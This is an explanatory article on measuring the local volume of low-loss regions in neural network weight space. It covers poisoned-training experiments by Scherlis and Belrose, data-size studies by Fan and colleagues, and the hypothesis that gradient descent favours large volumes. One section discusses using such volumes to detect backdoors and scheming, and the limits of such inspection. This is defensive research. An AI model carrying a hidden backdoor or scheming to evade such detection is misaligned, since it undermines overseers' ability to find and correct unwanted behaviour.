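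Poisoned training, which also rewards wrong answers on a separate set of images, produced an image network with a smaller final volume than ordinary training. But the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. The order reversed after about 30,000 steps, around the time its losses on the validation and poison images separated. Scherlis and Belrose think the poisoned loss only slowed learning at first, and overfitting later shrank the network's region. The estimated probabilities for these networks are so small that their exponents are in the millions.

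#### Why the authors connect this to AI safety

Scherlis and Belrose hope that local volumes can eventually help detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger, as well as scheming and other unwanted hidden behaviour. The poisoned network's volume was smaller even when they measured behaviour only on clean training images, on which the two networks performed equally well. An inspector might therefore notice extra complexity without knowing which inputs reveal it.

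The experiment included an ordinary network with the same architecture for comparison, which an inspector would usually lack. A small volume by itself could also mean that the network has learned a lot of useful information.

### Good networks can have small volumes too

Fan and colleagues tested that possibility by comparing networks that had learned from different amounts of data. They measured the ordinary volume of the region with low training loss, adjusting for the scale of each layer. Like Scherlis and Belrose, they found that poisoned networks had smaller regions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding mislabelled examples equal to about 3% of the training set was enough to make the region noticeably smaller.

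They then trained networks on extra examples with correct labels. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits also fits any 60 of them, so they could measure its region using the loss on those 60 images alone. Its region was smaller than that of a network trained only on the 60 images, but its test accuracy was higher, at 97.7% compared with 67.5%. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, where a convolutional network reached 75.5% with all the data and 23.0% with a thousandth of it.

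A small volume therefore doesn't by itself mean poor generalisation, because it can come from fitting wrong labels or from learning more about the right ones. In these image tasks, gradient descent tended to find large regions at every amount of data, but with little data the networks in those regions generalised badly. The tendency to find large regions supports the idea that gradient descent favours large volumes.

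More training data also shrank the regions that training found. For image tasks, the longest distance from the trained weights to the edge of the region fell roughly as a power of the number of training examples. For the basic MNIST network, the exponent was −0.18, so ten times as much data shortened this distance by about a third. In a network with 100,000 weights, the same reduction in every direction would shrink the volume by a factor of around 10^18,000.

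Training did not always favour large regions. On the spiral problem and modular arithmetic, training with enough data sometimes found smaller regions than those of networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues also extended training on modular arithmetic from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data. Training loss barely changed, but test accuracy rose sharply and the local volume fell steadily.

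Networks in larger regions did have better test accuracy when the researchers varied the batch size on a fixed dataset, and when training explicitly searched for flat regions. The relation between volume and generalisation thus depends on what makes the networks differ.

### One region is not the total

None of these measurements tests the volume hypothesis directly, because a local volume does not show how many other regions contain similar networks.

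In modular arithmetic, Zhang, Shang and colleagues found that typical low-loss networks generalise when the task is to add two numbers, whereas Fan and colleagues found that the region around a network shrinks as it learns to generalise. Both findings can be true if generalising networks occupy many more regions than networks that don't generalise. This is only one possible explanation, because the two studies also used different architectures and distributions over weights.

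Some of the missing volume comes from reordering the units of a hidden layer, which leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 1,000 units has about 4 × 10^2,567 orderings. Many other weight settings produce the same function by using surplus units differently, as in the examples of Kobialka and colleagues. These settings often lie along curves, so a straight line between two of them may pass through networks that behave differently. The star-shaped region then contains only some of these settings. Two networks with the same architecture have the same number of reorderings, so the volume from reordering roughly cancels when they are compared, but the volume from the other settings may not.

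There are also many more ways to generalise badly than to generalise well. With ten classes, 10,000 test images have 10^10,000 possible labellings, nearly all of them bad. The image networks that Scherlis and Belrose measured have volumes with exponents in the millions, so a difference of a few per cent between a good and a bad network's exponents could outweigh the number of bad labellings. But nobody knows how many separate regions share each labelling, or whether poisoned networks are representative of bad interpolators. The simple volume estimates can also be too small by millions of orders of magnitude, so their errors could exceed the difference between good and bad networks.

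Even exact total volumes would not determine what SGD finds. For two sets of low-loss networks *A* and *B*, Scherlis and Belrose write

$$
\log\frac{P(\text{training ends in }A)}{P(\text{training ends in }B)} = \log\frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(B)} + \log\frac{\bar f_A}{\bar f_B},
$$

where μ is prior probability and *f̄* is the average factor by which training raises or lowers the probability density within a set. A modest version of their hypothesis is that the volume term is larger than the density term. To test it, they propose estimating the prior probability of the initial weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. This would measure SGD's preference directly, and comparing it with the volume of the networks that show the behaviour would reveal how much of the preference volume explains.
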